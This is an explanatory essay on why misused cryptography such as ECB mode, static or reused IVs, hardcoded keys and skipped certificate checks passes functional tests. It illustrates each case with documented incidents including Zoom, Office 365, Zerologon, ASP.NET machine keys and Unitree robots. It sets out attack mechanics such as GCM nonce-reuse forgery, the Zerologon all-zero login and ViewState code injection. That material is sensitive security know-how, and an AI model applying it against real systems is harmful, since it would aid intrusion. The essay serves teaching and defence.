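# Why misused security mechanisms pass functional testing

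## What does a functional test check, and what does a security mechanism promise?

Software protects data with security mechanisms such as encryption, which makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, and certificate verification, which confirms that a connection leads to the right server. A programmer can misuse a sound mechanism by calling it in a way that removes its protection. Four common kinds of misuse are encrypting in a weak mode, reusing a starting value that should change with every message, writing the secret key into the program's code, and skipping the certificate check. Functional tests check that software gives the intended result on the inputs it should handle. They tend to pass despite misuse because messages usually still arrive and users can still log in.

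### The DeepSeek iPhone app

The iPhone chat app from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a well-documented example. The security company NowSecure published an assessment of it on February 6, 2025. NowSecure described it as the top iPhone app since January 25, though KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, placed it third among free apps in Apple's store that day. NowSecure ran the app on real phones and reported four faults in one piece of its encryption code: an outdated cipher called Triple DES, a hardcoded key, an empty initialization vector (IV), and reuse of the IV. It also found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, Apple's built-in block on unencrypted connections, for the whole app.

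NowSecure's published trace shows the hardcoded key protecting only a user ID that the app itself had generated. NowSecure captured the trace by attaching a tool to the function that encrypts and decrypts data on the phone. The trace shows no conversations encrypted with that key, and the chat addresses in NowSecure's list begin with "https", which marks an encrypted connection. The unencrypted data was registration and device data, such as the phone's language setting and operating system. NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, gave KrebsOnSecurity a broader account, in which the app encrypted portions of the responses from DeepSeek's servers, but the published trace doesn't show this.

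NowSecure sells app testing and uses its report to invite readers to become customers, so its more alarming language deserves some skepticism. The technical findings are more credible because the company published the tracing script for others to run. KrebsOnSecurity asked DeepSeek and Apple for comment and printed no reply from either.

The recorded call successfully decrypted a value using a fixed key and no IV. The app also completed its registration steps when NowSecure set up the network to attack its traffic. Someone checking only whether the app could register a phone and read back a stored ID would have found no problems.

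### Tests, oracles and the parts of encryption

ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, defines functional testing as evaluating the functions a system should perform, or "what" it should do. It lists security under non-functional testing, along with performance, usability and portability. Under this definition, a team can finish its functional testing without examining security at all. The syllabus does treat non-functional testing as necessary, and it warns that discovering non-functional defects late can threaten a project.

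Any test also needs a rule for deciding whether a result is right, which testers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle might accept an output only if it equals the input times itself. Oracles can be wrong, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes one such error, a "miss", in which the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong. An oracle that checks only the final output will miss any fault that doesn't change that output.

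Encryption has several parts, and a programmer can get each of them wrong separately. The main part is usually a block cipher, a function that uses a secret key to scramble a block of data of fixed size, which anyone with the key can unscramble. Triple DES uses 8-byte blocks, and its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses 16-byte blocks. Most messages are longer than one block, so the program also needs a mode, a rule for applying the cipher to block after block. The simplest, electronic codebook mode (ECB), encrypts each block separately, so equal blocks give equal ciphertext (the encrypted output). In other common modes, the result also depends on an initialization vector (IV), which should be fresh for each message so that equal messages encrypt differently. A static IV is the same for every message, and so is an empty IV such as the one in the DeepSeek app.

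Certificates belong to a different mechanism. Encrypting a connection achieves little if an impostor sits at the other end, so a server presents a certificate, a signed digital document that ties its name to its key. According to Apple's *Preventing Insecure Network Connections*, an iPhone by default checks four things:

- the certificate's signature is intact;
- the certificate has not expired;
- the name on it matches the server's name;
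- a chain of further signatures leads back to an authority that the phone already trusts.

Disabling App Transport Security does not disable these checks. Apple's documentation for the setting, *NSAllowsArbitraryLoads*, explains that it allows unencrypted connections, while encrypted ones still undergo the default evaluation. Developers who use the setting must justify it to Apple when they submit the app. The DeepSeek app has a hardcoded key, a static IV and a disabled safeguard, but NowSecure's findings do not include a skipped certificate check.

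The remaining term is the adversary, meaning anyone who tries to learn or do what the mechanism should prevent. Cryptographers model the adversary as a procedure with a stated kind of access. They make that access generous because, as UNC Greensboro's *Formal Models for Cryptography* explains, a system that withstands a powerful attacker will also withstand a more limited one.

### Correctness and security as separate definitions

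Cryptography has a precise version of "the encryption works". Oregon State University's *The Basics of Provable Security*, a textbook chapter by Mike Rosulek, calls it correctness. Write Enc for the encryption procedure, Dec for decryption, *k* for a key and *m* for a message. A scheme is correct if, for every key and every message,

Pr[ Dec(*k*, Enc(*k*, *m*)) = *m* ] = 1.

This definition means that decrypting an encrypted message with the same key always returns the message. It includes a probability because encryption may involve random choices, such as drawing an IV. Lecture slides from Boston University give the same definition as a short program: generate a key, encrypt a text, decrypt the result, and return "true" if the two texts match. This is almost exactly a round-trip test, except that the definition covers all keys and messages, while a tester tries only a handful.

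Security needs another kind of definition because it concerns what somebody else can find out. The standard definition for encryption, indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), is stated as a game between an adversary and a referee.

1. The referee draws a random key, keeps it secret, and flips a coin.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length and hands over both.
3. The referee encrypts the first message if the coin came up heads and the second if it came up tails, and returns the ciphertext.
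4. The adversary may repeat this with as many new pairs as it can afford. The key and the coin stay the same.
5. The adversary guesses which way the coin fell.

A blind guess is right half the time. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better. UT Austin's *CS 346*, a cryptography course, measures the adversary's success by its advantage. If *b* is the coin (0 or 1) and *b′* the guess, the advantage is

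| Pr[ *b′* = 1 given *b* = 0 ] − Pr[ *b′* = 1 given *b* = 1 ] |.

An adversary who learns nothing guesses 1 equally often in both cases and has an advantage of 0, while one who can always tell the cases apart has an advantage of 1. Security requires the advantage to be negligible, meaning too small to matter for any feasible amount of computation.

The game lets the adversary choose the messages, which real eavesdroppers can seldom do. Rosulek justifies this by explaining that a scheme that survives the game leaks nothing about the message, even to someone who already knew it was one of only two possibilities. Real attackers often know that much. For example, they may know that a message to a bank is either an approval or a refusal, but not which.

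Step 4 matters in practice because most software uses one key for many messages. Rosulek's chapter begins with a simpler game in which the referee draws a new key for every message. Lecture notes from UC Berkeley prove that when a key is reused, no deterministic scheme (one that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext) can be secure, because the adversary can have a message encrypted once and recognise its ciphertext when it appears again. ECB and static IVs both fail for this reason. *Status Update on the Review of the NIST Block Cipher Modes* (Mouha, 2022) lists the five basic modes in the US standard and marks all except ECB as secure in this sense.

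Rosulek says that a definition states a security property if it involves an adversary, and a correctness property otherwise. A round-trip test involves no adversary, so it checks correctness, not security.

### A cipher that does nothing

The gap between the definitions is clearest in an extreme case that Rosulek mentions, where encryption and decryption both return their input unchanged, so that Enc(*k*, *m*) = *m*. The correctness equation holds for every key and message, so a round-trip test passes no matter how often it is run or which messages it uses. In the security game, the adversary submits "approve" and "decline", receives "decline" back unchanged, and always identifies the coin flip correctly. Its advantage is 1, the worst possible score for a scheme.

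An encryption scheme can also be secure without being correct. If it outputs a string of zeros for every message, the adversary learns nothing and has an advantage of 0, but the recipient cannot recover the message either. Neither correctness nor security implies the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The do-nothing cipher exists as an internet standard. Glenn and Kent (1998), in *The NULL Encryption Algorithm and Its Use With IPsec*, defined it as NULL(*b*) = *b*. IPsec, a set of protocols for protecting internet traffic, is sometimes used to confirm where data came from without hiding it, and NULL then fills the slot where a cipher would go. The document is partly a joke, and notes that NULL accepts keys of various lengths, with no measurable gain in security from longer ones. It also includes test vectors, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs that programmers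 can check their work against. In each pair, the output is the same as the input. A correct implementation passes all of these tests but, as Glenn and Kent state, provides no confidentiality.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (1997) made the same point about ordinary products in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, where he compared encryption software with a safe. Opening a safe with the right combination is no evidence that it will keep out a safecracker. With a word processor, he noted, a successful printout does show that the print function works. The safe comparison is apt because the owner's test and the burglar's attempt are different events, and repeating the owner's test any number of times gives no information about whether the burglar would succeed.

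Certificate verification also has a correctness requirement and a security requirement. Correctness requires the program to connect to the genuine server, and security requires it to reject impostors. Code that accepts every certificate fully meets the correctness requirement, even though it also accepts impostors.

### Misuse and broken algorithms

Some functional tests would catch the NULL cipher. If a programmer wanted AES and compared the program's output with published AES values, the mismatch would be obvious. Misuses such as a hardcoded key or ECB mode are harder to catch this way because AES still computes the correct output.

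This is why misuse should be distinguished from a weakness in the algorithm itself, and the DeepSeek app had both. NowSecure called Triple DES a "known broken" algorithm, which is rather too strong. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, disallowed it for new encryption after December 31, 2023 but still permits it for decrypting already encrypted data. Its main weakness is its short block, which makes repetitions likely as data accumulates; from 2017 NIST capped its use at 2^20 blocks, or about 8 megabytes, under one set of keys. A short user ID is far below that limit. The hardcoded key is a much more direct problem, since anyone can extract it from a copy of the app, and the IND-CPA game starts from the assumption that the adversary does not have the key. If DeepSeek's developers had replaced Triple DES with AES and changed nothing else, the user ID would have been no better protected.

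Schneier's *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (1998) described products that "void the warranty" of their cryptography in this way, for instance by reusing random values that should never repeat. Later counts suggest that such misuse is the larger part of the problem. *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, by Lazar, Chen and colleagues, examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities recorded in a public database between January 2011 and May 2014. It found that 83% were individual applications misusing cryptographic libraries, the shared code that implements the algorithms, and only 17% were bugs in the libraries themselves. These figures cover only reported flaws, so they don't show how common misuse is in software generally. The pattern seems to have lasted. *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, reviewed published security advisories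 and repeatedly found that the mathematics was intact but the code had skipped a check.

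## How do ECB mode and a static initialization vector leak data while decryption still works?

With ECB mode or a static IV, AES still encrypts every block correctly, and anyone with the key can recover the message. Data leaks through repetition, because an outsider can compare pieces of ciphertext to tell which pieces of the plaintext (the original message) are equal. In some modes, that is enough to read the text or forge a message.

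### ECB: a payroll example

Suppose a payroll program stores a 32-byte record for each employee, with the name in the first 16 bytes and the salary in the last 16. It encrypts all the records with AES in ECB mode under one key. Each record fills two AES blocks. The table shows invented values for the first two bytes of each ciphertext block.

| Name | Salary block | Encrypted name | Encrypted salary |
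|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | salary: 00052000 | 7c 1e … | b0 4a … |
| Ben | salary: 00052000 | 29 d3 … | b0 4a … |
| Chloe | salary: 00071000 | e5 8f … | 61 c7 … |

Anyone who copies the encrypted columns can see that Ana and Ben earn the same, though not how much. Ben knows his own salary, so if he gets the copy, he also learns Ana's.

ECB doesn't protect against rearrangement either. An adversary can substitute one ciphertext block for another without affecting how its neighbours decrypt (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023, *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*). If Ben can write to the table, he can paste Chloe's encrypted salary over his own. The program will then decrypt a well-formed record that lists his salary as 71,000.

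A programmer might test the encryption like this, where each "assert" line fails the test if its condition is false:

```
key = new_random_key()
for record in [ana, ben, chloe]:
    ciphertext = encrypt(key, record)
    assert ciphertext != record
    assert decrypt(key, ciphertext) == record
```

The first assertion passes because AES has scrambled both blocks; the NULL cipher would fail it. The second, the round-trip test, passes because decryption reverses each block separately. The loop produces the two matching salary blocks, but it discards Ana's ciphertext before it creates Ben's, and no line compares them. A comparison with published AES values would also pass because, as Mouha and Dworkin explain, using a block cipher "directly" on one block is the same as ECB.

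An adversary can win the IND-CPA game against ECB by submitting one message that repeats the same 16-byte block twice and another made of two different 16-byte blocks. If the two halves of the returned ciphertext match, the referee encrypted the first message, and if they differ, the second. Under a given key, AES never encrypts two different blocks to the same output, so this guess is always right and the advantage is 1.

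ECB is harmless in a few narrow uses, such as encrypting a single block of random data that never repeats, but developers choose it for other reasons too. Mouha and Dworkin call it the easiest mode to implement, since it needs no IV, and list several products with recorded ECB vulnerabilities. In April 2023, NIST decided to limit its approval of ECB to uses that its other standards specifically allow. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a later NIST draft (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), proposed retiring ECB for confidentiality altogether.

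### Zoom and Office 365

The video-calling app Zoom used ECB during its rapid growth at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Zoom claimed in its documentation that it used AES with 256-bit keys where possible. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020) that Zoom encrypted each meeting's audio and video in ECB mode with a single 128-bit key shared by all participants. According to Citizen Lab, Zoom appealed to users because it "just worked".

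Citizen Lab recorded the internet traffic of its own Zoom meetings and noticed that the length of each encrypted piece was a multiple of 16 bytes, which suggested AES. It found the meeting key in the program's memory and used it to decrypt the traffic into playable video and sound. This proved that Zoom used ECB, but it didn't exploit ECB's weakness, since anyone with the key can decrypt any mode. Citizen Lab was more worried about the key, which Zoom's servers generated and which, in one test, a server apparently in Beijing sent to a participant.

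It is less clear how much an observer without the key could have learned. The usual demonstration of ECB's weakness is a picture of a penguin whose outline remains visible after encryption. Citizen Lab concedes in a footnote that the outline would be harder to see if the original picture had been compressed, and Zoom compressed its video. *Zoom Cryptography and Authentication Problems* (2020), a post on a Columbia University computer scientist's blog, calls the use of ECB an egregious flaw but "probably not a real threat" in this setting, except perhaps from a major intelligence agency. The official vulnerability record, as reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2020-11500* (2020), rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.5 out of 10. The blog post's estimate seems better supported, because nobody in these accounts recovered a Zoom call from patterns in the encrypted data.

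An ordinary test of Zoom would have two people join a call and check that they can see and hear each other. It passes because both apps hold the same key and decrypt every block. The test doesn't include an eavesdropper on the network.

Microsoft's Office 365 Message Encryption sends a protected email as an encrypted attachment, which the recipient can open after proving their identity. *Flaw in Microsoft Office 365 Message Encryption could expose email contents* (2022), from the Finnish security company WithSecure, reported that the attachments used ECB. Someone with a large collection of them could find where blocks repeat within each message, match those patterns against other emails and files, and infer some or all of the contents. Letting customers supply their own keys made no difference, since the analysis doesn't involve the key.

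The Japanese edition of the full advisory, WithSecure's *Microsoft Office 365 メッセージ暗号化の安全でない動作モードについて* (2022), includes an image extracted from a protected email and describes Microsoft's response. WithSecure researcher Harry Sintonen reported the flaw on January 11, 2022, and received a $5,000 reward eight days later. In September, Microsoft told him that the report did not meet its bar for a security fix and that it had not changed any code.

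Office 365 for IT Pros' *Researchers Worry About Office 365 Message Encryption* (2022) argues for less alarm because an attacker who can intercept mail leaving Office 365 will probably capture a vast amount of unprotected email, which is much easier to read. That is true, but people use Message Encryption for their most sensitive messages. Microsoft itself recommended it for material such as medical records, according to ITPro's *Office 365's encryption feature can be easily hacked, warns WithSecure*. WithSecure was also concerned about stolen archives and backups, where an attacker has many old messages and plenty of time.

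Microsoft eventually changed the mode. In *Encryption algorithm changes in Microsoft Purview Information Protection*, Moser (2023) announced on the company's security blog that cipher block chaining (CBC), which uses an IV, would become the default from August 2023. He named backward compatibility as the main obstacle. Exchange Server, the mail software that many organisations run themselves, couldn't yet decrypt protected messages in the new mode. If an organisation neither installed an update nor opted out, its Exchange Server would fail to decrypt protected mail for phones and some other uses.

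A tester would have sent a protected email, opened it as the recipient, and perhaps repeated this with older Microsoft software. With ECB, these checks all passed. With the safer mode, the check on Exchange Server would have failed until the update, so the insecure mode did better in functional testing. The change also doesn't protect messages already sent, because their senders can't re-encrypt copies that other people hold.

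### A static IV in CBC mode

CBC mode hides repetition within a message by mixing each block with the one before it. The mixing operation is XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Applying XOR twice with the same value restores the original. If *P*₁, *P*₂, … are the plaintext blocks and *E* is the block cipher under the secret key, the ciphertext blocks are

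*C*₁ = *E*(*P*₁ ⊕ IV), and then *Cᵢ* = *E*(*Pᵢ* ⊕ *Cᵢ*₋₁).

The first block has no block before it, so the IV takes that place. A fresh IV changes *C*₁, which changes *C*₂, and so on through the message. If the IV never changes, messages that start the same way have ciphertexts that start the same way.

Take two payment orders of three blocks each:

| Block | First order | Second order | Ciphertext blocks |
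|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAY TO: J. SMITH | PAY TO: J. SMITH | equal |
| 2 | AMOUNT: 00000450 | AMOUNT: 00009900 | different |
| 3 | REF: MARCH RENT | REF: MARCH RENT | different |

An observer learns that both payments go to the same person and that the orders differ from the second block on. The third blocks look unrelated, although their plaintexts match, because the difference in the second block carries into the third. ECB would have exposed that match too. CBC with a static IV therefore leaks less than ECB, but it can still leak a lot about letters, forms and database records with standard openings.

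A static IV makes CBC deterministic, so an adversary can win the IND-CPA game by recognising a repeated message, again with advantage 1.

The payroll test passes unchanged with this code. Each ciphertext differs from its record, and decryption recovers the record because it uses the same constant IV. A static IV also makes some tests easier to pass. A program that draws fresh IVs fails the round-trip test if the programmer forgets to store each IV beside its ciphertext, a step that a constant IV makes unnecessary. Some test suites also store an expected ciphertext and check that the program still produces it after every change. A program with a static IV passes this check, but one that correctly draws random IVs fails it.

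CBC needs an IV that changes and, according to Mouha and Dworkin, is also unpredictable. TLS 1.0, an early version of the protocol that secures web connections, used the last block of the previous ciphertext as the next IV. Attackers could see that block before the next encryption, and the BEAST attack of 2011 exploited this.

### A static IV in counter mode

A static IV does much more damage in counter mode. The program encrypts a counter that starts from the IV and goes up by one for each block, which produces random-looking bytes called the keystream. It then XORs the keystream with the message. To decrypt, the recipient generates the same keystream and XORs it with the ciphertext.

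If two messages start from the same key and IV, they get the same keystream *K*. Anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts cancels it:

*C* ⊕ *C*′ = (*P* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*P*′ ⊕ *K*) = *P* ⊕ *P*′.

Here is the calculation for the four-letter messages HOLD and SELL, with bytes in hexadecimal and an invented keystream:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 48 | 4F | 4C | 44 |
| SELL | 53 | 45 | 4C | 4C |
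| Keystream | 9F | 3A | C4 | 17 |
| Encrypted HOLD | D7 | 75 | 88 | 53 |
| Encrypted SELL | CC | 7F | 88 | 5B |
| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 1B | 0A | 00 | 08 |

The last row doesn't depend on the keystream. The 00 means that both messages have the same third letter. If the observer knows or guesses that the first message was HOLD, XORing its bytes with the last row gives 53 45 4C 4C, which spells SELL. *Friends don't let friends reuse IVs* (2024), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, shows the same effect with pictures of two cartoon mascots. Each encrypted picture looks like noise, but XORing the two makes both mascots visible.

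*Carelessness versus craftsmanship in cryptography* (Trail of Bits, 2026) examines two popular AES libraries, aes-js and pyaes, that make this mistake easy. If the programmer gives no IV in counter mode, both libraries start from 1 every time, without warning. The introductory example in the pyaes documentation supplies only a key, so anyone who copies it gets a static IV. GitHub estimated that over 700,000 projects depended on aes-js, directly or indirectly, and nearly 23,000 on pyaes. Many of these won't be vulnerable in practice, and Trail of Bits found numerous programs in which the reuse did little harm or other problems were worse.

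Trail of Bits found one seriously affected project, strongMan, a web tool for managing virtual private network (VPN) connections. Administrators could store credentials and start connections as expected, but strongMan used pyaes to encrypt the private keys and certificates in its database with one key and the default IV. Because certificates are public, an attacker with a copy of the database could XOR an encrypted certificate with its known contents to obtain the keystream, then XOR that keystream with the encrypted private keys to read them. Even without a certificate, Trail of Bits could recover the secret factors of two encrypted RSA keys of a common size in seconds. With the private keys, an attacker could impersonate the people and machines they belonged to.

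The NVD record *CVE-2026-25998* lists version 0.2.0 as the fix. That version encrypts each stored value with its own key and a random IV. The libraries' default IV also applied outside counter mode. Weinelt's (2026) patch, *Raise on default IV*, makes pyaes stop with an error when a programmer supplies no IV in CBC or two other modes.

A round-trip test of strongMan would save a private key, load it again and check that the two copies match. It would pass because the library also restarts the counter at 1 for decryption. A test that starts a VPN connection with the loaded key would pass for the same reason. Official testing also has trouble with counter mode, because the standard lets each program choose how to form its counter values. Mouha and Dworkin quote NIST's AES validation documents, which state that an automated test for this mode is impossible. NIST instead requires someone to review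 the design by hand.

### Forgery in GCM

Counter mode also lets an attacker change messages. An attacker who knows that a ciphertext contains HOLD can XOR it with 1B 0A 00 08, and the recipient will decrypt the result to SELL. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) prevents this by adding a tag, a short value that the sender computes from the ciphertext and secret information. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. In GCM, programmers usually call the IV a nonce, short for "number used once".

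Repeating a nonce in GCM exposes the XOR of the plaintexts, as in counter mode, and also gives away the secret behind the tags. For a message of one block, with no additional data, the tag is

*T* = *C*·*H*² ⊕ *L*·*H* ⊕ *S*.

*C* is the ciphertext and *L* encodes its length. *H* is the authentication key, which depends only on the encryption key. *S* is a mask that depends on both the encryption key and the nonce. The multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit values, under which XOR plays the part of addition. With fresh nonces, *S* is different each time and hides everything else. If two messages of the same length share a nonce, *L* and *S* are the same in both and cancel:

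*T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂ = (*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂)·*H*².

The attacker can see everything in this equation except *H*. Dividing by *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ gives *H*², and every value in this system has exactly one square root, so the attacker obtains *H*. Longer messages give a longer equation, which may have several candidate solutions. Mouha and Dworkin credit the attack to the cryptographer Antoine Joux. To replace a ciphertext *C* with *C*′ of the same length, the attacker computes the new tag as *T* ⊕ (*C* ⊕ *C*′)·*H*². Because *H* stays the same until the key changes, this also works on later messages that have fresh nonces.

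A careful test suite for GCM includes a negative test that changes one byte of the ciphertext and checks that decryption rejects it. This test still passes with a static nonce because the tester doesn't compute a new tag to match the altered ciphertext, as an attacker would.

In its 2024 article, Trail of Bits described a related fault in a client's program that used ChaCha20-Poly1305, a different cipher with a similar kind of tag. Each participant numbered its messages from 0 and used each number only once as a nonce, so a test of any single participant would have found no repeats. But each pair of participants shared one key for both directions, so the first message from Alice to Bob had the same key and nonce as the first from Bob to Alice. The message contents were random enough to stay hidden, but the authentication key leaked, and an attacker could have altered messages to make honest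 participants look malicious.

### Zerologon: an all-zero IV in a login check

A static IV can also break a login system, where no secret message is involved. Netlogon is a Microsoft protocol through which computers on a company network identify themselves to the domain controller, the Windows server that manages the network's accounts. Tervoort (2020), in *Zerologon*, showed that an attacker could pass this check without a password. A normal login works as follows:

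1. The computer and the server send each other random 8-byte values called challenges.
2. Both sides combine the two challenges with a secret derived from the computer's password. The result is a session key, which is new for every attempt.
3. The computer encrypts its own challenge with the session key and sends the result as proof that it knows the password.
4. The server does the same calculation and accepts the login if the results match.

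Step 3 uses an unusual mode called CFB8, which encrypts one byte at a time. It runs AES on a 16-byte window that initially contains the IV, then XORs the first byte of the output with the first byte of the message to get a ciphertext byte. The window then drops its first byte and adds the ciphertext byte at the end, and the process repeats for the next message byte.

Netlogon's specification fixed the IV at 16 zero bytes, and an attacker can also pick a challenge of eight zero bytes. AES encrypts a 16-byte window that starts as the IV, and for one session key in 256, the first byte of its output is zero. XORing that byte with the first zero of the challenge gives zero, which enters the window and leaves it unchanged, so every later step also gives zero. The correct proof for that session is therefore eight zero bytes, which the attacker can send without knowing the key.

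The attacker couldn't tell in advance which sessions would have such a key, but could keep trying, because the server's fresh challenge changed the session key on every attempt and Windows did not lock computer accounts after failed logins. Tervoort calculated that a login would succeed after an average of 256 attempts, which took about three seconds. The attacker could then send more zeros to set an empty password for the domain controller's own account, and go on to take over the whole network. The attack required only a network connection to the server. Microsoft gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and released a patch in August 2020.

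Until then, employees saw computers that logged in normally. A test with the right password passes because both sides calculate the same proof. A test with a wrong password also passes, because the computer's challenge is random, so the two proofs almost never match and the server refuses the login, as it should. Even a tester who tried the all-zero login once would have a 255 in 256 chance of seeing the server correctly refuse it. Checking the code against Microsoft's specification wouldn't have helped, because the specification called for the zero IV, and a program that used a random one would have failed to log in.

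## Why does software run normally with a hardcoded key or with verification switched off?

Hardcoding a key or skipping certificate verification doesn't change what happens when an honest user connects to an honest server. With a hardcoded key, an attacker can take the key from any copy of the program and decrypt messages, so the encryption mode hardly matters. ECB mode and static IVs, by contrast, leak information even when the key stays secret. A program that skips certificate verification may have a fresh, secret key, but it may have agreed on that key with an impostor.

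### One key in every copy

Suppose the maker of the payroll program corrects its mode and IVs but hardcodes a single AES key, then sells the program to two companies. Each company can save its records and read them back, because the program encrypts and decrypts with the same key. But if one company gets the other's database, it can open the file in its own copy of the program and read every salary without having to find the key. A tester at either company has only one copy of the program and one set of records, so nothing looks wrong.

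The correctness equation holds for every key, including a hardcoded one. But in the IND-CPA game, an adversary with a copy of the program can decrypt the challenge ciphertext, which gives an advantage of 1.

Programs also use secret keys to confirm where data came from. They attach a message authentication code (MAC), which works like the tag in GCM. Anyone with the key can compute a valid MAC, so a hardcoded key lets attackers forge data as well as read it.

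### Copied keys in ASP.NET websites

A key in a configuration file that many installations share has the same problem. Websites built with Microsoft's ASP.NET Web Forms keep part of a page's state in a hidden field called ViewState, which the browser sends back with the next request. The server attaches a MAC to this field to detect tampering, and can also encrypt it. The two keys for this are called machine keys.

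A server can generate its own machine keys, but a site that runs on several servers needs the same keys on all of them, because one server may have to accept a page that another produced. Administrators can therefore enter fixed values by hand. Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) reported that some developers had copied these values from public documentation and code repositories. Microsoft found over 3,000 publicly disclosed keys and removed sample keys from its own documentation.

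In December 2024, Microsoft saw an attacker use one of the public keys to run code on a website's server. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker builds a ViewState field that contains malicious code and protects it with the public keys.
2. The attacker sends it to the website as an ordinary request.
3. The server decrypts and validates the field successfully, "because the right keys are used", then loads the code and runs it.

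A tester might submit a form and check that the page keeps its state. A more careful tester might alter the ViewState field and check that the server refuses it. Both tests pass with a copied key, because the second tester doesn't compute a new MAC for the altered field.

Some software vendors publish the keys themselves. In 2025, CyberScoop, a security news site, reported an attack on Sitecore, a system for managing websites. Sitecore's deployment guides had included a sample machine key since at least 2017, and some customers had used it unchanged.

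*Exploitation of KnowledgeDeliver via ViewState Deserialization Vulnerability* (Sugiyama, Revelant and Potaczek, 2026) describes an attack that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in late 2025. The target was KnowledgeDeliver, a Japanese system for online courses. Until February 24, 2026, its vendor gave every customer a standard configuration file with the same machine keys. Anyone who obtained the keys from one installation could attack every other one on the public internet. The attacker changed a script on the site so that visitors saw a fake security alert and a prompt to install a plugin that infected their computers.

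Sugiyama and colleagues also explain how the attack appears in the server's log. When an attacker tries the wrong key, the server logs that the ViewState "failed integrity check". When the key is right, the ViewState passes that check and the server logs instead that it was invalid, but by then the attacker's code may already have run. The MAC check worked as designed by confirming that the sender had the key, but having the key was no longer evidence that the sender was the website.

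### Fixed keys in Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes walking robots, including models that police and military forces use. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from a group that publishes security flaws, describes how the robots protect their software updates. Each update file contains a number called a seed. The robot combines the seed with constants stored in its update program to produce the key that decrypts the file. Robots of the same generation use the same constants. Andreas Makris, who discovered the flaw, could therefore unpack Unitree's updates, and anyone with the constants can build new ones that a robot will accept.

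An ordinary test would package an update, install it on a robot and check that the new version runs. The test would pass because Unitree's packaging software and the robot derive the same key. An attacker who knows the constants can derive that key too, so the robot cannot distinguish the attacker's package from Unitree's.

In Unitree's present design, the key that opens genuine updates can also be used to create forged ones. AHA! suggests using digital signatures instead. Unitree would sign each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robots would contain only the matching public key. A public key can check signatures but can't create them, so extracting it from a robot would not help an attacker forge an update.

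The advisory rates the flaw as high severity (7.8 out of 10), but an attacker needs special access to the robot. At the time of publication, nobody had publicly documented a way to install a false update on a robot without its owner's knowledge. AHA! didn't contact Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports, so the advisory doesn't include Unitree's view.

Attackers could reach another fixed key more easily. Unitree's robots accept Bluetooth messages for Wi-Fi setup. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-60250*, a public vulnerability record, four models (the Go2, G1, H1 and B2) decrypted these messages with the same key and IV. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that Makris had published the keys on the social network X in July 2025. He and Kevin Finisterre then showed that an attacker could take over a robot through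 this connection and use it to infect others automatically. An owner setting up Wi-Fi would have seen the robot connect as expected.

Vendors still hardcode cryptographic keys. GCVE's catalogue page *Use of Hard-coded Cryptographic Key* lists 682 such vulnerabilities. In one from October 2026, EnergizeLab's firmware updater used a single AES key for all installations.

### What remains without certificate verification

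When a program opens a secure connection, it can agree on a new key with any machine that follows the protocol. Only certificate verification establishes whose machine it is. To verify a certificate, the program must check the expiry date, the host name and the chain of trust (the signatures leading back to an authority it already trusts).

The chain-of-trust check and the host name check block different attacks. Without the chain-of-trust check, an attacker can use a self-signed certificate with any name on it. Without the host name check, an attacker can buy a domain, get a genuine certificate for it, and present that certificate while posing as a bank.

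If a program skips verification, its connection is still encrypted, but whoever answers can be at the other end. Someone who only records the traffic can't read it, but a man-in-the-middle attacker, who intercepts the connection and answers in the server's place, can read everything. This attacker can also open a second connection to the real server and pass messages between it and the program. The user of a banking app would then see the correct balance and could make payments, so the app can work normally even during an attack.

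### Attacks on banking and payment software

For *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) tried this attack on software other than web browsers. They ran the programs on two laptops, an Android phone and an iPad, and fed these devices false address information so that each program connected to an old laptop acting as the attacker. They assumed the attacker controls the network and owns some ordinary certificates, but can't forge certificates, steal a real server's private key or control a certificate authority.

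The attacking laptop presented three certificates. The table shows how each one fares in a correct check, with the real server's certificate for comparison.

| Certificate | Chain of trust | Host name |
|---|---|---|
| Self-signed, with the right name | fails | passes |
| Self-signed, with a wrong name | fails | fails |
| Genuine, but issued to the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us | passes | fails |
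| The real server's own | passes | passes |

A program that omits the chain check accepts a certificate with an untrusted chain, and one that omits the name check accepts a certificate issued for a different name. Both also accept the real server's valid certificate, as does a program that checks nothing, so connecting to the real server gives the same result whichever checks are missing.

Whenever a program accepted one of the three false certificates, Georgiev and colleagues examined its source code, or took the program apart if the source was not public, to find the cause. The failures included the Android app of Chase, a major US bank, and software from Amazon and PayPal that online shops used to send customers' payment details. Four popular shopping-cart programs failed too, along with the instant messengers Trillian and AIM and several tools for managing cloud servers. These are some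 of the causes:

| Software | What the code did | What it failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chase's Android app | Replaced the standard check with code that returned before calling it | The certificate |
| Trillian | Never asked the OpenSSL library for the result of its check, and never compared names | Chain and host name |
| Rackspace's iPhone app | Left a setting at 0 because the app never displayed the switch for it | Chain and host name |
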